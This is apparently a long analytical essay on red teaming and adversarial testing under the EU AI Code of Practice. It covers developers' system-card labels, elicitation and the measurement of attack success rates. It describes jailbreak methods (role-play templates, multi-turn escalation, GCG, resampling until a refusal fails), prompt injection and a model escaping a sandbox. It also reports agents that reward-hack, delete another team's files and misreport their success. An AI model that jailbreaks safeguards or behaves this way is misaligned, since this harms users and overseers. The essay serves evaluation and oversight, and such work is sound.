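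The exemption covers external evaluation but not the company's own, so Appendix 3.3 still requires the company to test the safeguards it relies on. If it tests them honestly, it should find the role-play and lose the exemption.

A company might also try to compare models in a chain, B to A and then C to B, with a small increase in ability each time. The Code does not explicitly forbid this. But a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2 describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of it. The better reading is that B cannot serve as a reference until someone completes the missing parts.

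Another exception covers companies that can't find a qualified external evaluator. They must start searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The wording allows these gaps, but they have not been documented. Outsiders would struggle to document them because Model Reports go to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary.

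### Refusal training is a safeguard

Measure 5.1 lists "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests" as an example of a safety mitigation. The Model Report covers evaluations and mitigations separately, so a company could not describe its training in place of its evaluations. Annex XI of the Act, by contrast, puts adversarial testing and fine-tuning under the same item.

The Code does not use the term "adversarial training", but training a chatbot to refuse the seven jailbreaks would clearly be a mitigation. The company would also have to describe the mitigation's limitations. The Code gives the example that such training can make bad behaviour harder to spot in later tests.

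"Fine-tuning" can mean either mitigation or evaluation. Under Measure 5.1, a developer fine-tunes the model to make it safer. Under Appendix 3.2, an evaluator fine-tunes a copy to bring out its full ability, and under Appendix 3.3, a tester does so to break the safeguards. A report that mentions "safety fine-tuning work" therefore needs to specify whether customers received the resulting model.

### Two companies, two arguments

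How much adversarial testing the Code requires depends mostly on why a company thinks a risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies are each assessing whether the model they are about to release in the EU could help someone make a biological weapon. One argues that its model isn't capable enough to help, while the other admits that its model is, but argues that refusal training and filters stop people from using that ability.

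Both companies use the same test, 200 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, and have decided that a model that scores 60% is dangerous without strong safeguards. The Code requires measurable risk tiers of this kind but lets each company set the thresholds.

Lyon's ordinary model answers 44 of 200 questions correctly, or 22%, but refuses 130. Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, so Lyon also tests a copy without refusal training, which answers 82 correctly. With search tools and several attempts per question, the copy answers 96 correctly, or 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 55%.

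Lyon is still below 60%, but the gap is much smaller than it first seemed. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainties such as poor elicitation. If better tools could plausibly add another ten points, Lyon's argument may not hold.

Lyon has to do very little jailbreak testing under Appendix 3.3, because its decision does not depend on refusals. Anyone who bypassed them would still have a model that could not help much. Most of Lyon's effort should go into elicitation, where a mistake would be most dangerous. Lyon also needs some open-ended testing and, unless an exception applies, external evaluators.

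Lyon could follow the Code closely without doing anything it called adversarial testing, but Article 55 requires such testing for every model in this class. Lyon could reasonably answer that its evaluations were adversarial testing, because the evaluators removed the model's refusals and pushed it as a determined criminal would. The AI Office might reply that the evaluators were measuring an ability, not looking for a failure. Lyon could avoid this argument by having a few specialists attack the finished model for a week or two and recording the results as adversarial testing.

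Lyon's position changes if its model knows little biology because the company removed biology papers from the training data. Measure 5.1 lists filtering training data as a mitigation, so Lyon's claim about the model's ability would depend on a safeguard, and Appendix 3.3 would require Lyon to stress-test that safeguard. It could do so by fine-tuning a copy on the missing papers and measuring how far the score rises. This matters most if Lyon plans to publish the weights, since anyone could then fine-tune the model in the same way.

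Without safeguards, Dublin's model answers 156 of the 200 questions correctly (78%). Dublin's whole case therefore depends on the safeguards, and it must do adversarial testing at close to the greatest depth the Code can require. A stored set of attack prompts might show that the safeguards work as planned against familiar attacks, but not whether a skilled person could get around them. Appendix 3.3 also requires Dublin to consider this, using at least state-of-the-art techniques.

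A defensible programme for Dublin might give a team with expertise in both biology and jailbreaks at least 20 business days. The team would attack the refusal training with the filters switched off, then the filters alone, then the complete system. If Dublin lets customers fine-tune the model, the team would also try attacks that use fine-tuning. Dublin must also consider how likely its safeguards are to weaken, so it needs a plan to test them against new jailbreaks after release.

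A provider must still elicit its model's full capabilities even if it admits that the model is dangerous. The Code requires its risk tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached, and the provider needs a good measurement to show that. The Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

| | Lyon: "the model can't" | Dublin: "the safeguards hold" |
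|---|---|---|
| Mistake that would matter most | Underestimating the model's ability | Overestimating the safeguards |
| Elicitation | The main work | Still needed, to rule out the next tier |
| Attacks on safeguards under the Code | Very few, unless the model's inability comes from filtered data | Extensive, with current techniques |
| Open-ended testing | Yes | Yes |
| External evaluators | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, unless an exception applies |
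| Adversarial testing under Article 55 | Yes | Yes |

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" but sets no pass mark. The company decides what is sufficient and justifies that decision to the AI Office. It could plausibly go ahead if its testers needed 300 hours to find one unreliable jailbreak, but not if one of them found a reliable jailbreak in a single morning.

Lyon may not be able to use its argument for long. If its next model scores 66%, Lyon will have to rely on safeguards it has barely tested and do the same kind of work as Dublin before release. As models become more capable, more companies will be in Dublin's position.

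### What changed from the third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on March 11, 2025, had 16 commitments on safety and security. It already had separate commitments for risk analysis, which included model evaluations, and for safety mitigations. None of the 16 commitments mentioned red teaming or adversarial testing. The ten final commitments don't either, and red teaming appears only in the measures and appendices beneath them.

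The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws mainly on the third draft and so gives some indirect evidence about that draft's more detailed measures. It has a heading for "Exploratory research and open-ended red-teaming". The final Measure 3.2 requires "open-ended testing" and lists red teaming among its examples. If METR's heading followed the draft's wording, the drafters kept the requirement that testing be open-ended but dropped the requirement that somebody play the adversary. However, METR also drew on companies' existing safety policies, so the phrase may have come from those. METR's (2025) version for the final Code has headings for mitigation effectiveness, qualified teams and adequate resources, which closely match Appendix 3.

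The draft required an independent external assessment before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The final version replaces that phrase with the comparison to a reference model and adds the exception for companies that can't find an evaluator. The comparison is easier to check than a claim of sufficient safety, but it relies partly on benchmark scores as a proxy for risk. The drafters said in the draft's opening pages that they would try to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". They might answer that this proxy is necessary because every minor release would otherwise need a new external evaluation.

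### Guidance from the AI Office

When they published the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changed. They also recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027.

The AI Office has since worked on who may act as an external evaluator, and in June 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on the subject. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for experience with in-depth evaluations, "including red teaming, uplift studies, white-box evaluations". In a white-box evaluation, testers can examine the inside of the model as well as its answers. The AI Office therefore treats red teaming as a kind of evaluation, as the Code does, and also counts tests of safeguards as evaluation.

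Experts from 19 organisations attended the online workshop on July 15. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, the AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The Code already requires evaluators to be financially independent of the company, but a small laboratory might earn half its income from testing one company's models. A score could help officials decide whether that laboratory is independent enough. The AI Office describes its position as provisional.

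A scoring system of this kind would help Dublin choose a competent outside laboratory, but not decide whether that laboratory should attack the safeguards or only run the 200 questions. The AI Office could settle this question without amending the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance. It could advise, for instance, that a company relying on safeguards should have outsiders attack them, and that a company relying on its model's inability should have outsiders check the elicitation.

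## How developers' safety reports label their tests

Under the Code, a company sends its Model Report to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. Outsiders who want to know how a company tested its model therefore rely mostly on the safety reports it publishes, usually called system cards or model cards. Developers choose their own headings, and two companies can use the same heading for quite different work.

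Four documents from 2026 show the range. xAI, which tends to disclose less than its American rivals, published a card for Grok 4.20 in April (xAI, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, whose card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

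| Developer and model | Developer's term | What the testers did | Reported outcome or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cyber evaluations | Measured hacking skills such as exploiting software flaws | Mythos 5 scored far above the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 about level with it |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Internal and external red-teaming | Staff and outsiders attacked the safeguards against hacking | Anthropic considers the filters effective at detecting hacking requests |
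| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Regression testing | Reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods | Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Automated red-teaming | Ran new rounds of attacks with its latest in-house attackers | OpenAI used the attacks to check that its new safety training had worked |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Requests from "adversarial human red-teaming" | Compared two models' answers to difficult requests, some from real users | Astra answered more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol |
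| OpenAI, GPT-6.2, according to Mowshowitz | Jailbreak resistance | Checked whether the new models resisted jailbreaks | Resistance had slipped, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Adversarial robustness | Assessed how severe jailbreaks were and how well the model resisted them | Separate sections on hacking and on chemical and biological harm |
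| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Adversarial robustness | Sent the model single messages built from stored jailbreak templates | Grok refused almost all harmful requests in chat |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Red-teaming | Gave outside evaluators an early version to attack | Several subjects, mainly catastrophic risk |

In this table, "red-teaming" covers at least three things: attacks by a program, attacks by people and, in one row, only the source of some of the requests. A human tester found those requests by searching, and OpenAI then gave them to two models and compared the answers. That makes the test an evaluation, so the heading in OpenAI's card, "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts", is a fair name for it.

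Developers also use "red-teaming" for tests that measure a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biology and chemistry tests that Anthropic reported for Claude 4 Opus, including expert red-teaming by the consultancy Deloitte, a trial of whether the model helps people acquire bioweapons, and a set of knowledge questions. Since the red-teaming is listed with these other tests, the red team's job was presumably to judge how much the model could help an attacker rather than whether its refusals hold.

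The headings on misuse in Google's report don't mention red teaming, although the section on adversarial robustness covers jailbreaks. A reader who searched those headings for "red teaming" would wrongly conclude that Google had not done any.

### Which version the testers attacked

A test result can depend as much on the version of the model as on the method. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved.

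This explains why "cyber evaluations" of one model produced the odd pair of scores in the table's first row. When Fable 5's filters detect a hacking task, they pass it to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score mostly reflects the filters and an older model. The Mythos 5 score is much better evidence of what the model could do if someone got past the filters.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an outside report, by METR, on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2. That report is useful, but it is not evidence that outsiders attacked Fable's safeguards.

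The definition of a failure can also change between versions. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code. A tester who got Fable 5 to help with such a search could have reported it as a finding, but the same conversation is ordinary use of Fable 5.1.

xAI's outside evaluators received "an early version of the checkpoint", meaning a saved copy of the model from before its release. Companies often do this because outsiders need time and the final version may be ready only days before launch. But later versions are not always more resistant. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly mitigated. A good result on an early copy of Grok 4.20 is therefore weak evidence about the released model unless xAI repeated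 the attacks.

### Where the label and the test differ

An earlier Anthropic card has a section on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content such as a web page or file take over a model working on a task. Two consecutive headings in that section are "Gray Swan Agent Red Teaming benchmark for tool use" and "Robustness against adaptive attackers across surfaces".

A benchmark's tasks are fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker changes its approach when an attack fails. The section on the adaptive attacker is therefore probably closer to red teaming, even though only the benchmark section has "red teaming" in its heading. Anthropic was only using the benchmark's name, but a compliance officer who looked for the words "red teaming" as evidence of an open-ended search would pick the wrong section.

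xAI's test of "adversarial robustness" has a more serious mismatch. A jailbreak template is a ready-made wrapper, such as a role-play, with a gap for the harmful request. xAI checked whether its templates got Grok to answer requests that it would otherwise have refused. That is a sensible design, because if the model refuses the plain request and answers the wrapped one, the wrapper must have made the difference.

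In its summary of the results, xAI concludes that Grok refuses almost all harmful requests "even under adversarial attack". This overstates the test, which used only single messages from a stored set. "Even when users try our stored templates" would have been accurate. One of the invented chatbot's seven jailbreaks started with innocent questions and escalated over several turns, which no single-turn template can reproduce. xAI also ran AgentDojo, a published suite of tests for prompt injection, but it measures whether a model working as an agent gets hijacked and doesn't cover this kind of jailbreak.

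OpenAI's terms describe its tests of GPT-6 Astra much more accurately. "Regression testing" comes from software engineering, where it means rerunning old tests to make sure a change hasn't brought back an old bug. OpenAI used the term in that sense, for rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. This takes little effort, like rerunning the chatbot's seven jailbreaks, but OpenAI did not present it as a search for new failures. It searched for those with new rounds of automated red-teaming and with jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders. If OpenAI had also trained Astra on the output of the same automated attackers, their failure to break it would be less reassuring.

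OpenAI's card for Astra has separate headings for "Static Jailbreak Evaluations" and "Multiturn Jailbreak Evaluations", so a reader can tell from the headings roughly what each test involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, keeps the multi-turn heading but drops the static one. Static tests may have stopped being informative once the models passed nearly all of them, though that is a guess.

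News coverage can also confuse the labels after publication. 鲍's Chinese news report on the October card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives scores of 97.13% and 95.80% on a test of indirect prompt injection. According to the next sentence, OpenAI said the tests used "GPT-Red", an automated red-teaming method, to strengthen the models through adversarial training. A reader can't tell whether GPT-Red supplied the test, the training data or both. The reporter may have merged two separate statements by OpenAI.

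Some company documents separate testing from training. Google's (2026) update on its responsible AI work lists "scaled evaluations and red teaming" under testing, and fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and filters under mitigation. By contrast, Mowshowitz's outline of the GPT-6.2 card includes a section on "Safety Training and Evaluation". Annex XI of the AI Act also pairs the two.

### What a promise to red-team is worth

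Companies describe past tests in system cards and plans for future ones in frontier safety frameworks, the policies they promised at the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

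Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, the "peer ceiling". A company at the median could therefore triple its score by copying what its competitors had already promised.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
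| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Red teaming comes up most directly under risk identification, where the researchers looked for "open-ended red teaming", a process that would reveal dangers nobody had thought of. Most companies scored near zero on it because their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking, and do not define a way to detect anything else. A general promise to red-team a model for biological and hacking risks would therefore score little or nothing here.

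Stelling and colleagues also wanted thresholds set in pairs, so that if a measure of a model's danger reaches a certain level, a measure of its safeguards must reach a matching level. For example, a company could promise that once its model answers 60% of a set of biology questions correctly, it will not release the model until ten specialists have spent 300 hours testing the safeguards without finding a reliable jailbreak. An outsider with access to the records could check whether the company kept that promise. A promise to red-team "as appropriate" would be much harder to check, and the researchers found phrases of that kind in most of the frameworks, even for decisions as important as pausing development.

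Vague wording can also protect a company legally. California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, but what counts as a violation is unclear, according to Stelling and colleagues. A framework with few definite promises is also hard to violate. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later revisions without a clear justification.

The researchers acknowledge that their grades have limits. They assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Anthropic's framework, for example, scored only 34%, but the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a high level of detail on its biology and chemistry tests. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices.

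### How hard developers pushed their models

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers disclosed about models from 2025 with the standard for elicitation in Appendix 3.2 of the Code.

| Developer and model | Elicitation disclosed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extra thinking time, repeated attempts, tools, prompts revised after failures, and versions without refusal training |
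| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts and tools, plus versions without refusal training "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated attempts, tools, supporting software and improved prompts |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned |

The number of attempts alone can transform a result. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at some hacking challenges and counted a success if any of them worked. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of solving it at least once in n tries is

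1 − 0.9^n

which is 10% for one try, 41% for five and 72% for twelve. With 50 tries, the most that Google allowed in its hacking tests, it is over 99%. A criminal who can try as often as they like, and can tell when an attack has worked, is closer to the last figure than the first. So a company that reports 10% without giving the number of tries has left out something a reader needs.

OpenAI named several techniques, including versions of the model that it had trained to be helpful without refusing, but did not specify which evaluations used each one. So if GPT-5 did badly on a biology test, a reader could not rule out that it had refused some of the questions. The Future of Life Institute found clearer reporting at Anthropic, which disclosed using non-refusing versions in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

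"Not mentioned" describes what the five other companies published, and some of them may have done the work without writing about it. It also doesn't show that they broke the Code. Meta never signed it, and Llama 4 and R1 came out before its final text. xAI signed the safety chapter, but the Code requires companies to explain their elicitation to the AI Office, so xAI may have given a full account there without publishing one. Google's later report on Gemini 4 Argon is more explicit, with one section on elicitation in general and others on elicitation for hacking and for harmful manipulation.

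### How organisations decide what counts

Someone at each company decides which activities to call red teaming and how much time to give them. In *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li studied how this happens through 17 semi-structured interviews with people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others.

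The participants' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. Of the 15 people included in the breakdown by employer, six worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects.

Some participants were specialist red teamers, but others were content moderators, product managers or engineers who attacked models as one of several tasks. The researchers observe that the boundaries between red teaming, auditing and content moderation have blurred. If a company announced that 40 people had red-teamed its model, all 40 could be specialists, or most could be content moderators.

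Ren and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counted as red teaming. They excluded two people who red-teamed AI systems in textile factories and who looked for substandard textiles rather than harm to users. These testers were still trying to make an AI system fail, so they would fit the American definition of AI red teaming, which covers flaws in any AI system.

The researchers found that vulnerable red teamers were marginalised inside the organisations and that testing rarely started from the people who would use the product. Subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. The researchers attribute these problems to organisational resistance, inertia and what they call "mediocracy". For example, a team that gets its list of harms from a manager will tend to test for what is on the list. Its report can be accurate about every item and still omit harms that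 a teenager or a patient would run into on the first day.

Two concepts from organisational theory describe ways red teaming can go wrong. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the work doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a red team might complete every form and find none of the serious problems. An inspector could detect the first from missing records, but the second is harder to detect because the records would look complete.

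With 17 participants, the study can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. The participants were also mostly young and new to the work, and their experience in China may not match that of the teams behind the American system cards. The study is better evidence of how a red team's remit can shrink than of whether this happened at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Which of these tests would satisfy Article 55

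If all the models in the first table carry systemic risk, most of the activities listed there would count as adversarial testing under Article 55, but some would be much easier to defend as such than others.

OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra clearly counts as adversarial testing. It used new attacks and current tools, and OpenAI also used outside testers. The regression tests qualify too, though a company that ran only these would be relying on attacks its model had probably already learned to resist. Google's jailbreak tests also qualify, since Article 55 doesn't require the term "red teaming".

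xAI's templates would satisfy the least demanding reading, because xAI chose the inputs to cause failure. But by 2026 a set of single messages probably fell short of the state of the art, which the article also requires. The outside red-teaming strengthens xAI's position considerably. The AI Office could still ask why results from an early version should apply to the model that xAI released.

When Anthropic red-teamed Fable 5, its teams attacked the safeguards against hacking, which include filters that are separate from the model. Article 55 refers to adversarial testing "of the model", so a strict reader could argue that attacking a filter doesn't test the model. That argument would probably fail, because the testing is meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks and the filters are a large part of the mitigation. A provider could avoid the dispute by also attacking the model with its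 filters switched off.

Measurements of hacking skill are the hardest to classify. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert-led testing, and in one assessment Astra chained browser exploits to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain it. The model was the attacker here, as in OpenAI's July tests, so a provider that had run only tests like these would have to meet the adversarial part of the duty some other way. Safety training would not be enough. OpenAI used jailbreaks from automated red-teaming to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards, but only the search for those jailbreaks was a test.

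System cards alone can't settle any of this, because Article 55 requires developers to document their tests but not to publish them. The Future of Life Institute recorded no biology or chemistry evaluations for DeepSeek's R1, which shows only that it found no public ones. Showing that DeepSeek ran none would require its internal records or accounts from people who worked there.

Companies have some good reasons to publish less than they know. Criminals can use a working jailbreak until the developer fixes it, and published test questions can end up in training data. California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is available in a redacted version and lists "redaction scope and transparency"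 among the recent changes to the company's safety policy.

A less respectable reason is that organisations have strong incentives not to disclose red-team results that could embarrass them, as Ren and colleagues point out. Some companies publish unflattering findings anyway, even though critics can quote them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak, and Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

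Secrecy about attacks doesn't justify withholding how a company organised its tests. xAI's paragraph on outside testing leaves out who the evaluators were, how many testers there were, how many days they had and how the early version differed from the released one. xAI could add all of that in two sentences without helping anyone attack Grok.

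## Attack success rates read as safety scores

When a developer sums up its red teaming in one percentage, usually an attack success rate, outsiders need details about the testing even more, because small choices in how it is done can change the figure a lot. Companies and researchers cite these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard has worked, or that one jailbreak is better than the rest.

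Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rates often don't support these claims. The researchers, who all work at Microsoft, have no quarrel with red teams that look for failures without counting them. They set two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful:

- Conceptual coherence: the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare.
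- Measurement validity: each rate must measure its own quantity accurately.

They explain the first with a medical example. Nobody would compare the share of patients alive two years after starting a new drug with the share alive three years after starting the old one. Adding more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be wrong.

The name "attack success rate" can mislead, because the rate often measures the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that succeed. If a tester needs 50 attempts to get instructions for a phishing website, the rate is 2% by attempts and 100% by goals.

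### How many tries the attacker gets

Repeated tries raise an attack success rate just as they raise a score on hacking challenges. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 does is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A developer could truthfully report an attack success rate of 1% or 63% for this model, depending on how many attempts are counted. The table gives the chance of at least one success for other numbers of attempts.

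| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

In spring 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran a public red-teaming contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and 62,000 successes, or 3.4% of attempts. But according to The Decoder, every system failed under attack, so the success rate per system was 100%.

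The 63% figure also depends on every request having the same 1% chance of working on each try. A second model might always answer 10 of 1,000 harmful requests and never the other 990. Tested once per request, both models score about 1%. With 100 tries per request, the first model's rate rises to 63%, while the second's stays at 1%. So an official who has only the single-try rate can't work out how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

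The 392 in the table comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues critique. The study compared two attacks on a version of Llama 2, an older Meta model. GCG searches for a string of characters that gets the model to comply when added to a request. Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues' own method, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that their method was more effective.

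In the comparison, GCG refined its string over 500 steps and then got a single answer from the model. Generation Exploitation tried 49 settings with eight answers each, or 392 answers per request, and a program picked the most promising one. With that many tries, a request with only a 1% chance of success per answer would almost always succeed. Generation Exploitation's 89% success rate against GCG's 31% is therefore no evidence that it is the better attack, though it may be. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison in which GCG also gets 392 tries, using strings from its earlier steps.

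A rerun of part of the experiment used 100 harmful requests and 49 answers per request at each setting. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Randomness gave many requests that had never worked a small chance of working, and a 1% chance per answer becomes a 39% chance of at least one success over 49 answers.

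Repeating a plain request can work about as well as using a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each, but tried the plain requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 of those plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with very random sampling, and 83% worked at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an attack succeeded), so the figures are only roughly comparable. But anyone who reports a new jailbreak's best result out of 50 tries should first measure how often plain requests succeed within 50 tries.

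### Which requests, and who judges the answers

Each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests was supposed to break a rule in AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. In a few categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the requests at the first attempt, without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues also reported that jailbreaks on political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions.

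A few harmless requests can swamp the result. Suppose the invented chatbot from earlier complies with 2% of truly harmful requests, and a quarter of the requests in a new test are harmless questions that it always answers. Its measured rate would be

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 100% = 26.5%

A developer could also push the rate down by filling the test with blunt requests that every modern model refuses.

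Judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some real successes, and they count some harmless answers as successes. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts, then on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those rates would fit a judge that counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. A reader would think the first system safer, when the only difference is in the judge's mistakes. If the developer has checked the judge against human reviewers on both systems, it can correct for those mistakes and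 recover the true 50%. Few studies report such checks for each model separately.

Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, an error they rarely saw with other models. Judging errors can also depend on the attack. A jailbreak made of gibberish may cause a model to produce a rambling, made-up answer that is useless to a criminal but still counts as a success.

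### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a developer draws 300 requests at random from some large collection, sends each once, and gets no harmful answers. The true rate need not be zero. To find the highest rate that would still give a result this clean 5% of the time, solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 300 requests, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

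That bound covers one try at a random request from the same collection, but attackers don't pick their requests at random. If the collection contains no Morse code, a Morse code jailbreak could work every time without affecting the result. Attackers can also keep trying. The clean result is compatible with a success rate just under 1% per try, and at that rate, 100 independent tries would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

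The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a red-team exercise, because a red team's messages aren't a random sample. If ten testers send 4,000 messages and none works, 3/n is 0.075%, but a company would be making the same error if it announced that its model resists 99.9% of attacks. It can report only how hard its team tried and that none of the attacks worked.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, the company behind the 2025 contest, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It ranks models on 17 benchmarks. The benchmark that drew the most attention measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the checks on its work or takes a forbidden shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 MB that another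 team was still using.

Each of 20 models worked through 25 scenarios, with five runs of every variant. The score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

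This design meets the first condition well. Every model faces the same scenarios under the same rule, so their scores are comparable, and the gap between Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 is far too large to be chance. Small gaps could be chance, however. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer it to Gemini 4 Neon. There is also little reason to rank GPT-6.2 Astra above GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%. Because the models share scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario would be more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap.

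An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show where the cheating happened. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in all of them. The difference matters to a company that plans to use an agent for work like that one scenario.

On the second condition, the ranking depends on Gray Swan spotting cheating equally well in every model. This can be checked. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a similar benchmark for programming, used hidden tests, language-model judges and checks for edited test files to detect cheating, then compared all three methods with human review. The language-model judges did very well on clear cases. NIST describes its own counts of cheating more cautiously, as detections by its current tool and not as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

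Gray Swan doesn't publish its test items, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't inspect the scenarios the way Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the 160 requests. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

Comparisons with other cheating rates mostly fail the first condition. GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1% in AISI's hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Comparing that with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become 18 times more honest. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, but those sessions were ordinary work, not scenarios built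 to offer a shortcut.

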